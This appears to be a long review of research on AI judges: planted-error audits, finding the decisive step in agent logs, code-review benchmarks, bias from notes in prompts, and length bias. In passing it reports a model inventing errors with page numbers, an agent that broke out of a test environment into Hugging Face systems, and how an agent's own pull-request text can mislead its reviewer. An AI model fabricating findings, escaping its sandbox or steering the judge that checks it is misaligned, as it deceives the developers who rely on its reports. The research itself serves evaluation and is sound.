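In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues found an extreme case. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro web addresses from which to fetch 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors. The table shows the results by number of papers per request.

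| Papers per request | Papers tested | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 (33%) |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the requests with eight papers, Gemini missed most of the planted errors and instead reported phrases that appear in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It listed these phrases in the requested table, with page numbers and reasons.

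Gemini did best with seven papers and almost completely failed with eight, which doesn't fit well with Parekh and colleagues' description of a collapse as batch size grows. One extra paper is unlikely to have caused this drop. The model may instead have failed to fetch the larger batches and answered without reading them, a possibility that Parekh and colleagues call the main confound of their design. The samples are also small. Finding three errors out of six is compatible with a true detection rate from 19% to 81%, and the researchers scored only one run.

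The invented errors matter whatever caused them, because a developer who saw only the output could not have told these audits from the genuine ones. If a judge must quote the faulty text, a simple program can search the document for the quotation and reject the finding if it isn't there. This easily removes invented errors but doesn't recover missed ones.

Parekh and colleagues cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the unplanted errors that models had reported in technical documents and judged most of them to be real mistakes by the original writers. A planted-error test can therefore understate a model's precision. It can also overstate recall, because natural errors may be subtler than planted ones. Parekh and colleagues also cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues made from 83 published papers whose errors had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more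 than 21.1% of those errors.

### Finding the decisive mistake in an agent's log

An agent's log records its reasoning, the tools it used and their results at each step. When a run fails, a developer wants to know which step went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the rest of the run then went well.

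One example is a 49-step conversation between an airline booking agent and a customer with $200 to spend on changes. At step 13 the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required every flight in a booking to be in the same cabin class. It then tried several ways of paying for the upgrade, failed each time and transferred the customer to a human.

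The log contains nine errors, but only the forbidden offer at step 25 was decisive. The agent would have made that offer even if it had remembered the insurance fee, and the payment errors would not have followed without the offer. A judge that picks the first error in the log, or the one closest to the failure, gets the wrong answer.

Failed runs contain many errors besides the decisive ones. Three annotators working with Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or more than seven per run. Excluding the decisive mistakes, agents later repaired 62% of the errors, 31% persisted to the end of the run, and 7% stayed in the log but affected nothing. A judge therefore has to follow each error forward to see whether it mattered. People find this hard too. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement was 0.54 on which steps were wrong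 and only 0.38 on what became of the errors.

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 logs in which human experts had labelled each of the agent's 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, gave the right label to 81.6% of steps, but it located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of logs. The judges leaned towards calling steps correct, and they often mistook harmless exploration for progress.

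Fan and colleagues report that judges did worse on complex tasks. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash located the first error in 70% of logs from a question-answering task and 53% of logs from GAIA, a harder set of research questions. The small Qwen3-4B fell from 59% to 29%. This is weak evidence about length because the logs are short, averaging fewer than 16 steps for every task, and the best judge did almost as well on the longest ones as on GAIA.

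Qi and colleagues measured the effect of log length more directly. Existing methods named the exact decisive step in 35% to 50% of the shortest logs and in fewer than 15% of the longest. On 400 customer-service logs averaging 29 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 52.5% of the time when given the log in a single prompt. On 86 programming logs averaging 120 steps, it was right 17.4% of the time, and none of the six other models in that comparison did better.

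Weaker reading is not the only cause of this fall. Longer logs have more steps to choose from, so even an equally skilful judge would find it harder to name the exact one. The single-prompt judges also received logs that Qi and colleagues had cut to fit, so they may not have seen some of the evidence. The right answer becomes less certain too. Pairs of annotators agreed on the decisive step in 91% of the customer-service logs but only 67% of the programming logs, even after Qi and colleagues had discarded 24 programming logs on which no two annotators agreed.

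The judges also had no reference for what the agent should have done. To help the annotators, Qi and colleagues asked three of the same models for suggestions, giving them the correct task specification and details of the failed tests. On the programming logs, GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final human labels 56% of the time, compared with 10% when it worked from the log alone. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 17% to 49%. The annotators saw these suggestions, which may have influenced their labels, but the gains are large. Much of the difficulty seems to be in knowing what the agent should have done rather than in finding the right passage.

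### Filtering the log before judging it

One approach is to remove most of the log before the judge reads it. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on successful runs to compress and reconstruct each step. The network learns to reconstruct ordinary steps well, so a step it reconstructs badly is probably unusual. Their filter, DuoTrace, keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps, plus the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. An ordinary judge then reads only these steps.

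Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on 184 failed multi-agent runs. The filter raised accuracy at naming the responsible agent by 11.2 percentage points and accuracy at naming the decisive step by 7.7, averaged over six judging methods. GPT-5 improved from 16% to 30% on the decisive step, and the best combination reached 50%. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus, the filter cut token use on the longer logs by about 73%.

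The filter helped on short logs as well as long ones, so its benefit can't come only from making long inputs easier to judge. It also leaves the judge with fewer steps to blame that didn't cause the failure. However, the filter may discard an error that looks like a normal step, such as an agent confidently copying the wrong battery price into the bus report, before the judge sees it.

Qi and colleagues instead filter errors by their consequences. Their system gives the judge a detailed view of the current step and shorter summaries of distant ones. For each suspected error, the judge must quote both the mistaken claim and the text it contradicts. The system then discards errors the agent later repaired, unless the repair took more than half the run, and asks the judge to choose among the rest.

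With the same underlying model, this raised average accuracy over seven sets of logs from 25.7% to 34.1%. On the 86 programming logs, correct answers rose from 15 to 21. Most of the benefit came from the summaries. When Qi and colleagues replaced them with truncated logs, average accuracy on the customer-service and programming logs fell from 38.6% to 17.6%.

A more accurate diagnosis helped agents only slightly more than a crude one. Qi and colleagues gave an agent the diagnosis of its failed run and let it try again. Its success rate rose by an average of 10.8 points with their system's diagnosis and 9.2 points with one from a single prompt. They report no comparison with retrying without a diagnosis, so some of both gains may come from the retry itself.

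### Searching the log further

Other researchers keep the whole log and make the judge read more of it. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence that had been missed before.

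Judges in their experiments could open parts of a log with tools. After a judge gave its diagnosis, the researchers continued the conversation for three more turns, either only asking it to reconsider its answer or telling it to challenge the answer by looking for evidence it had not yet examined. The table shows scores on five sets of failed runs. Each set has its own scoring method, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

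| Set of failed runs | Runs | Median log (tokens) | GPT-5.5: once / reconsider / search | Claude Opus 4.8: once / reconsider / search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | 0.356 / 0.569 / 0.569 | 0.471 / 0.479 / 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | 0.429 / 0.459 / 0.494 | 0.482 / 0.488 / 0.543 |
| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | 0.182 / 0.212 / 0.242 | 0.091 / 0.091 / 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 29 | 7,200 | 0.310 / 0.345 / 0.241 | 0.414 / 0.379 / 0.379 |
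| Who&When | 126 | 2,400 | 0.516 / 0.492 / 0.437 | 0.373 / 0.349 / 0.349 |

Searching further helped both judges on the three sets with long logs. Claude Opus 4.8 improved very little when it reconsidered its answer without searching, which suggests that it had stopped reading too early. On the TRAIL logs, it had read about 20,000 tokens of distinct text before its first answer, a fifth of the length of a typical log, and the extra search raised this to 24,000. On the longest logs, GPT-5.5 gained as much from reconsidering as from searching, so not every early mistake comes from unread evidence.

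The gains come from small samples. On TELBench, each judge's improvement is two more correct answers out of 33. MegaRCA-Mix has only 50 runs, so a few verdicts can change the score substantially.

Repeated judging was no substitute for more reading. Raj and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each TRAIL log four times and took a majority vote. The score fell from 0.482 to 0.430, and the cost per log was nearly twice that of searching further. If the judge had missed errors only at random, voting should have helped. The result is consistent with all four readings missing the same errors, but it doesn't prove this, because a majority vote can also discard a real error that only one reading found.

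Using a larger model did not help either. After four turns, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 on the same logs and the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to the study's main judges, and the newer models may read further without being told to.

More searching can lower a judge's score on short logs. GPT-5.5's score on Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because the judge had already read nearly everything, so an instruction to challenge its answer gave it a reason to change the answer but no new evidence. The filter of Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy on the same 126 runs. A developer would therefore need to match the remedy to the length of the log.

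Searching did not help on the longest logs either. Raj and colleagues divided each set into thirds by size and compared Claude Opus 4.8's first answer with its last. In the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix, where a typical log would hold nearly 900,000 tokens, the model's score was the same after three extra turns of searching.

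## How well do judges find faults in large code changes and codebases?

The best judges now find most of the known bugs in an ordinary code change. In the largest recent test, the top model named 72% of them in its first five comments, compared with 48% for a model released five months earlier. Judges find fewer bugs as a change gets larger, but the size of the surrounding codebase seems to matter much less.

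Code also lets researchers test judges on real faults instead of planted ones. Software projects record every change and many of the bugs people later found, so researchers can check whether a judge would have caught those bugs at the time.

### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Most software projects accept new code through pull requests. A developer proposes changes with a title and a description, reviewers comment on them, and a maintainer merges them into the codebase. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, turned pull request records into a benchmark called CRBugBench to find out whether AI could both write and review a project's code with little human supervision.

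Half of the public tasks use bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge. The researchers looked for review comments that pointed out a bug and led the developer to change the code. The other half use bugs that reviewers missed and someone reported later. Suppose the software that charges a city's electric buses gets a new overnight schedule in March. In May a depot reports that late-arriving buses never charge, and a developer fixes the bug by changing two lines. The version history shows that the March pull request had last changed those lines, so the judge reviews the March change without knowing about the May report.

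This method can trace a bug to the wrong change, such as one that only renamed a variable on the faulty line. Yang, He and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to filter out such cases, then checked 40 bugs from the finished pipeline by hand. They found that 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected, so even a perfect judge might score only a little over 90%.

The finished benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two private repositories at one large company. The median public change is 189 lines long. Each judge was an agent that could search a copy of the repository and run code. It listed its findings, most severe first, without being told that the change contained a bug. Three models then voted on whether any finding matched the known bug, and their votes almost always agreed with the researchers' labels on a sample of 40 reviews.

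### Recall within five findings

The main measure is top-five recall, the share of known bugs that appear among the five findings a judge ranks as most severe. The table shows results as percentages for five of the ten models tested on the public tasks.

| Judge | Top five, bugs reviewers caught | Top five, bugs reviewers missed | Top five, average | Top finding only, average | Findings per review |
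|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 | 58.3 | 38.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 47.7 | 36.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.9 |

Recall rose by 24 points between Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 5, from July, partly because Opus 5 reported more findings. It averaged more than six per review, compared with about two for Opus 4.6. If only each judge's top finding counted, the gain would be 6 points. Yang, He and colleagues didn't count false alarms, so it's unclear how many of the extra findings would have wasted a developer's time.

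They also estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend on the benchmark's design, in which human reviewers had caught every bug in one half and none in the other. The combined figure is therefore 50% plus half of 64.2%. The benchmark excludes bugs that nobody ever found, which are probably harder for a judge too.

### Size of the change and size of the codebase

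To learn which bugs judges miss, Yang, He and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each feature of a task relates to the chance of detection while holding the other features fixed. It expresses each estimate as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance of detection means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

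The odds ratio for detection was 0.591 for each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of diff size. If the chance of detection were 60%, one such increase would lower it to 47% (odds of 1.5 × 0.591 = 0.89), and a second would lower it to 34%. Each increase multiplies the number of changed lines by the same factor. If that factor were four, two increases would take a diff from 189 lines to about 3,000.

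The table applies the same calculation to the other main features.

| Feature of the task | Odds ratio | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger diff, by one standard deviation | 0.591 | 47% |
| More mixed change (source code, tests, configuration) | 0.795 | 54% |
| Pull request that fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| Usability bug instead of a functional one | 0.454 | 41% |
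| Severe bug | 1.906 | 74% |
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.621 | 80% |
| Larger repository | No significant effect | 60% |

These are associations, and the one with diff size has at least two possible explanations. The judge may read a long diff less carefully. A larger change also probably contains more bugs, and only the known one counts toward the score, so a judge that lists five of ten real bugs will miss the known one half the time.

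Human reviewers also give each file less attention in larger changes. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests that changed several files. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a review comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But comments are only a rough sign of care, since files that drew more of them were no less likely to need a bug fix later.

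The result for repository size is more encouraging, because a judge of a small change doesn't seem to need the whole codebase. But recall was up to 25.5 points lower on the private repositories, which averaged more than 100,000 source files, than on the public ones, which averaged about 3,000. Only 22.8% of the private repositories' bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public repositories' bugs. Yang, He and colleagues estimate that this difference explains a fifth of the gap, or about 5 points.

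Some of the remaining gap may come from familiarity. Models were probably trained on much of the public code, and perhaps even on the later bug fixes, but not on the private code. A test on large public projects supports this explanation. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into nine projects, including Firefox, the V8 JavaScript engine and OpenSSL. Some of these projects have millions of lines of code, yet the best judge (either xAI's Grok 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given the margin of error) found more than three quarters of the flaws. Recall was lower for changes that touched more than five files, which again suggests that the size of the change matters.

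When an agent builds a new system over several weeks, no judge will have seen the resulting codebase in training. Results on the private repositories may therefore better predict how well a judge would review it.

### The right file, the wrong fault

Judges that missed a bug had usually opened the file containing it. Across six leading models in CRBugBench, 95.6% of reviews opened that file, 80.2% commented on it, and 56.2% identified the bug. Of the reviews that missed the bug, about a tenth never opened the file, a third opened it without commenting on it, and more than half commented on it but described a different problem.

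Yang, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in security reviews. In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different explanation of what was wrong. Scoring by location alone would have counted these misses as successes. Some of the rejected findings may describe real bugs, because the researchers graded each review against a single known flaw.

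These misses differ from those in long agent logs, where a judge may answer after reading only a small part of the text. A diff shows the judge which lines changed, so the remaining difficulty is working out what those lines do. None of these experiments tested a judge on a whole codebase, where it would have no diff to guide it, so their results are probably too optimistic for a finished project submitted all at once.

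Judges rarely ran the code, although doing so might help with diagnosis. They spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and took more turns (a median of 35, compared with 17). In a review of yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the changed code on them. It found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested, a fault that other judges missed.

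### What more effort buys

Yang, He and colleagues tried several ways of improving a review, and the cheapest was changing the prompt. The software that ran the agents prompted them by default to report only important findings. When the researchers asked instead for a comprehensive list ranked by severity, Opus 4.8's recall rose by 5.8 points and the cost rose by 10%.

The new prompt, which the researchers describe as encouraging exploration, may simply have made the judges less selective. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.3 points while processing less input, and its average review grew from 3.1 findings to 4.6. With the old prompt, it had apparently found some of these bugs but left them out of its reviews. Opus 5, which wrote long lists of findings by default, gained nothing.

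When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each change five times and another agent merged the results, recall rose by 4.7 points at 5.55 times the cost. The new prompt gave the same model a slightly larger gain at about a sixth of the price. Repeated reviews help most when each one finds different bugs, and these reviews apparently overlapped a lot.

More reasoning brought the largest gain. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from low to the maximum increased its recall from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. A developer might choose a small judge on a low setting to save money during training, but it would miss many bugs that the same model could find with more reasoning.

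Even the default reviews are expensive for use in training. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Scoring 16 attempts at one task, as Gunjal and colleagues did with much shorter answers, would cost about $48.

### Why other tests found so much less

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) reached much more pessimistic conclusions in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. In June, they tested five models on 100 small diffs with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. F1 was 0.657 on diffs of fewer than 10 lines and 0.043 on diffs of more than 150, so they named diff size as the main cause of the difference.

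Their data can't separate the effect of size from the effect of real code, because almost every comparison between small and large diffs is also a comparison between planted and real bugs. The diffs with planted bugs had at most 40 lines, and the counts in each size group imply that all but two of the diffs with real bugs were longer.

The labels are a bigger problem, because the real pull requests were bug fixes and Kumar and colleagues treated the lines that each fix changed or removed as the location of the bug. A judge saw a change that repaired a fault and lost marks unless it reported the fault as still present, so a sensible reviewer would score close to zero. The same researchers also ran Haiku 4.5 on Martian's benchmark, which has 50 real pull requests with problems listed by people, and it had an F1 of 0.364.

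Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested whether surrounding code helps a judge. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests in single prompts, and the best found 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Each model received the diff with a short summary, then with surrounding code added, and then with outlines of the tests added as well. All eight scored lower with the extra context. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135 and then 0.122, on a scale that combines recall and precision with penalties for invented faults. Performance fell most on issues that depend on nearby code, which the extra context should have made easier to find.

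Kumar attributes the drop to diluted attention, but the limit on prompt length could also explain it. The prompt with only the diff had about 2,000 tokens, and the one with the most context had about 2,500. The software aimed to fill half of the larger prompt, or 1,250 tokens, with surrounding code and tests. Since the prompt grew by only 500 tokens, this material must have displaced about 750 tokens of something else, probably parts of the diff. The median pull request in the dataset added 158 lines and removed 22, which alone would take about 1,800 tokens. Kumar's result is evidence against crowding a small prompt with preselected context, but it is weak evidence about an agent that can open any file it needs while still seeing the change.

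All of these tests included Claude Haiku 4.5, so its results show how much the choice of bugs matters when the model stays the same.

| Test | What counted as a fault | What the judge could read | Haiku 4.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, real pull requests | Lines that a bug fix changed | One prompt | F1 of 0.07 |
| Martian's benchmark | Problems listed by people | One prompt | Recall of 41%, F1 of 0.36 |
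| Kumar | Issues raised by human reviewers | One prompt with the diff | Recall of 31% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Bugs that reviewers caught | The whole repository | Recall of 43% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Bugs that reviewers missed | The whole repository | Recall of 23% |

Poor labels account for the near-zero score. In the other tests, recall varied by about 20 points depending on which faults were used, and the highest and lowest scores came from the same benchmark. The choice of model made a larger difference. With the same tasks and tools, Opus 5's recall was 39 points higher than Haiku 4.5's.

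The benefit of exploring the repository is harder to measure. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also traced bugs to the pull requests that introduced them, but its judges worked from the diff. GPT-5 mini found about 23% of 174 bugs in a single pass and 34% when it could criticise and revise its own review. In CRBugBench, where it could explore the repository, the same model found 33% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Exploration therefore gave this model no obvious advantage, although *CR-Bench-v2* was made easier by removing bugs that a model judged undetectable from the code alone. A stronger model might make better use of the repository, but nobody has published a comparison of Opus 5 with and without access to it on the same tasks.

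A single prompt can work well if the judge has a reference. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a model compared proposed patches with a correct one and decided whether each would pass the tests. With a single prompt, it was right 80% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that many cases require the judge to explore code outside the patch.

### Rejecting correct code

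A judge can also report faults in code that works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models decided whether each solution met its written requirement. They answered yes or no, either alone, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a proposed fix.

Asking judges to explain their verdict and propose a fix made some of them much stricter. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to explain and fix. On a larger set, the share rose from 36% to 88%. Across both sets, GPT-4o accepted 23 fewer buggy programs with the longer prompt but rejected 344 more correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became only slightly stricter, and Mistral's small model rejected fewer correct solutions when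 it had to explain its verdict without proposing a fix.

In nearly half of the explanations for these wrong verdicts, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it rejected the code for breaking a requirement that the task didn't contain. Asking for a fix presumably suggests that the code has a fault, so a developer who wants a reliable verdict should probably ask for the verdict separately.

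Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on tests. If the original passed, the system usually overruled the rejection. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate on the 164 tasks fell from 55% to 16%. But the tests included the ones that came with each benchmark, and a developer who has such tests can check the code directly and has much less need for a judge.

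These results come from older models and short functions, so they don't measure how often current judges raise false alarms on large changes. Yang, Yang and colleagues provide more recent evidence from repaired versions of the 265 changes in their security test. They note that agents often gave nearly the same warning about the repaired code as about the flawed code, naming the same function and the same kind of flaw. The agents had recognised code that looked dangerous without checking whether it had been fixed.

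There is a trade-off between missing faults and raising too many alarms. In the same test, adding OpenAI's Codex Security plug-in to a model lowered the model's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports for a developer to read.

Companies report few false alarms when they use judges on their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that assigns more agents to larger changes. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, although they may have ignored some wrong findings without marking them. The tool averaged 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 0.75 findings per 100 lines on the large changes and more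 than one per 100 on the small ones. Judges may miss more in large changes, but large changes may also contain more routine code.

### Notes that sway a judge

A remark about code can change a judge's verdict on it. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, one correct and one incorrect in each pair. They added a note about each answer to the judge's prompt and left the code unchanged. One pair of notes described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative.

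The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, chose the first answer in the code-writing tasks.

| What the note said about the first answer | Chose it when it was correct | Chose it when it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 61% | 56% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% | 92% |
| Refined revision of the other answer | 87% | 83% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |

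The notes almost completely determined this judge's verdicts. Without them it was still very weak, choosing the first answer nearly as often when it was incorrect as when it was correct. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B was more accurate, and the note about tone made it about 9 points more likely to choose the first answer. However, it gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time.

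Notes about the correct answer also affected a more capable GPT model. Its accuracy in choosing the correct unit test fell from 77% without notes to 63% when a note credited the correct answer to a well-known model, and to 61% when a note said the answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia. In code repair, a note calling the correct answer a refined revision raised accuracy from 83% to 93%.

To save money, Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT model only with the correct answer in first place. In this design, a note that pulls the judge towards the first answer raises accuracy, so the gain in code repair doesn't show that the judge became better at finding bugs. The falls in accuracy are clear evidence of harm, because the judge switched away from correct answers it had previously chosen. A note claiming that the judge's own model family had written the first answer changed accuracy by at most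 3 points.

The descriptions and code comments in real pull requests can mislead a judge. In one CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every judge approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A coding agent usually writes the description and comments as well as the code it submits, so it controls some of the text that can mislead its judge.

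## Do judges reward length itself?

Some judges reward length itself, at least on short answers. Judges tested in 2023 mostly preferred longer text, but by 2025 the preference depended on the model and the judging prompt. None of the studies below tested whether padding a 10,000-token report raises its score.

Length bias means preferring the longer (or the shorter) of two outputs when their quality is equal. It is hard to demonstrate mainly because a longer output may also be better. A 25-page bus report may beat a 5-page one because it covers winter range and the depot's power supply, and a judge that prefers it for that reason isn't biased. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to vary length while holding quality fixed, or estimate how much of the preference comes from quality.

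### Padded lists and travel blogs

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) held quality fixed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to reword each list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. A list of five items thus became ten, with every point made twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

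Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested for length bias in ordinary answers. A small model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared pairs of them in both orders. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer.

The longer blogs may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with people's on a set of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they chose the longer conversation and often disagreed when they chose the shorter one. They concluded that GPT-4 prefers longer answers more than people do.

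That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because people in this dataset also tended to prefer longer answers. Suppose people and the judge each pick the longer answer 65% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. The judge will then agree with people 65% of the time when they chose the longer answer and 35% of the time when they chose the shorter one, even though both prefer longer answers equally often.

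### Taking length out of a win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate and remove the effect of length on a judge's preferences in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answers.

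AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people also tended to prefer longer answers. Developers then began to compete on its public leaderboard, and the score turned out to be easy to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

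Their correction models the judge's verdict on each instruction as a logistic regression:

P(win) = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψγ*)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. *θ* is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The term *ψγ* adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, where *γ* is how difficult it is for the baseline and *ψ* is how much that difficulty matters for this model. The middle term captures length, where *d* is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *φ* is how strongly the judge responds to them. Because tanh flattens as its input grows, each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before.

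Suppose *θ* + *ψγ* is −0.4, *φ* is 1, *s* is 200 words, and the model's answer is 200 words longer than the baseline's. Then tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is 0.36, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. An answer 400 words longer would have a 64% chance. To remove the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues set *d* to zero, as if both answers were equally long. Only −0.4 remains, and the predicted chance drops to 40%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all 805 instructions.

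After this correction, the same GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The correction created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of *φ* reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

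### When the longer answer deserves to win

The regression removes the effect of length, but longer answers often have more content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) assume that an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader couldn't predict from the question.

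Repeating a text makes it longer without adding information, so it helps separate the effects of length and information. When Hu and colleagues repeated GPT-4's answers three times, the win rate against the single copies fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost by a wide margin. But thorough answers that GPT-4 wrote to cover all relevant aspects beat its ordinary answers, and concise answers lost to the ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that judges favour longer answers mainly because they contain more information.

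They then asked people to make the same comparisons. The table shows what percentage of the time three kinds of GPT-4 answer beat its ordinary answer.

| Type of answer | Win rate with human judges | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, with a request for relevance and logic | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

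People favoured detailed answers over concise ones by 51 points and GPT-4 by 50, so on this test GPT-4 was no more sensitive to length than people were. The length-controlled rate was much further from the human verdicts than the raw rate was.

A developer who wants to know what people prefer should therefore be wary of the length correction. It estimates which answer would win if both were equally long, and it doesn't distinguish useful extra pages from useless ones. Agreement with people doesn't prove quality either, since a tired annotator may also mistake detail for merit.

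Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths before the comparison instead of adjusting afterwards. They wrote reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. GPT-4 and people then agreed to within about one point on all three kinds of answer. To judge a 25-page report, this method would need a reference of similar length.

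The same objection applies to a second result in the paper. Ten reward models all scored detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary answers above concise ones. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but people ranked the three kinds in the same order. Similarly, *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for examining evaluation results, found that the length of MT-Bench answers correlated strongly with winning, both when GPT-4 judged and when human experts did.

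### Two audits from 2026

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that differ mainly in length. For 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter answer was about the first 40% of a complete one (182 words on average, down from 485), so a good judge should prefer the complete answer.

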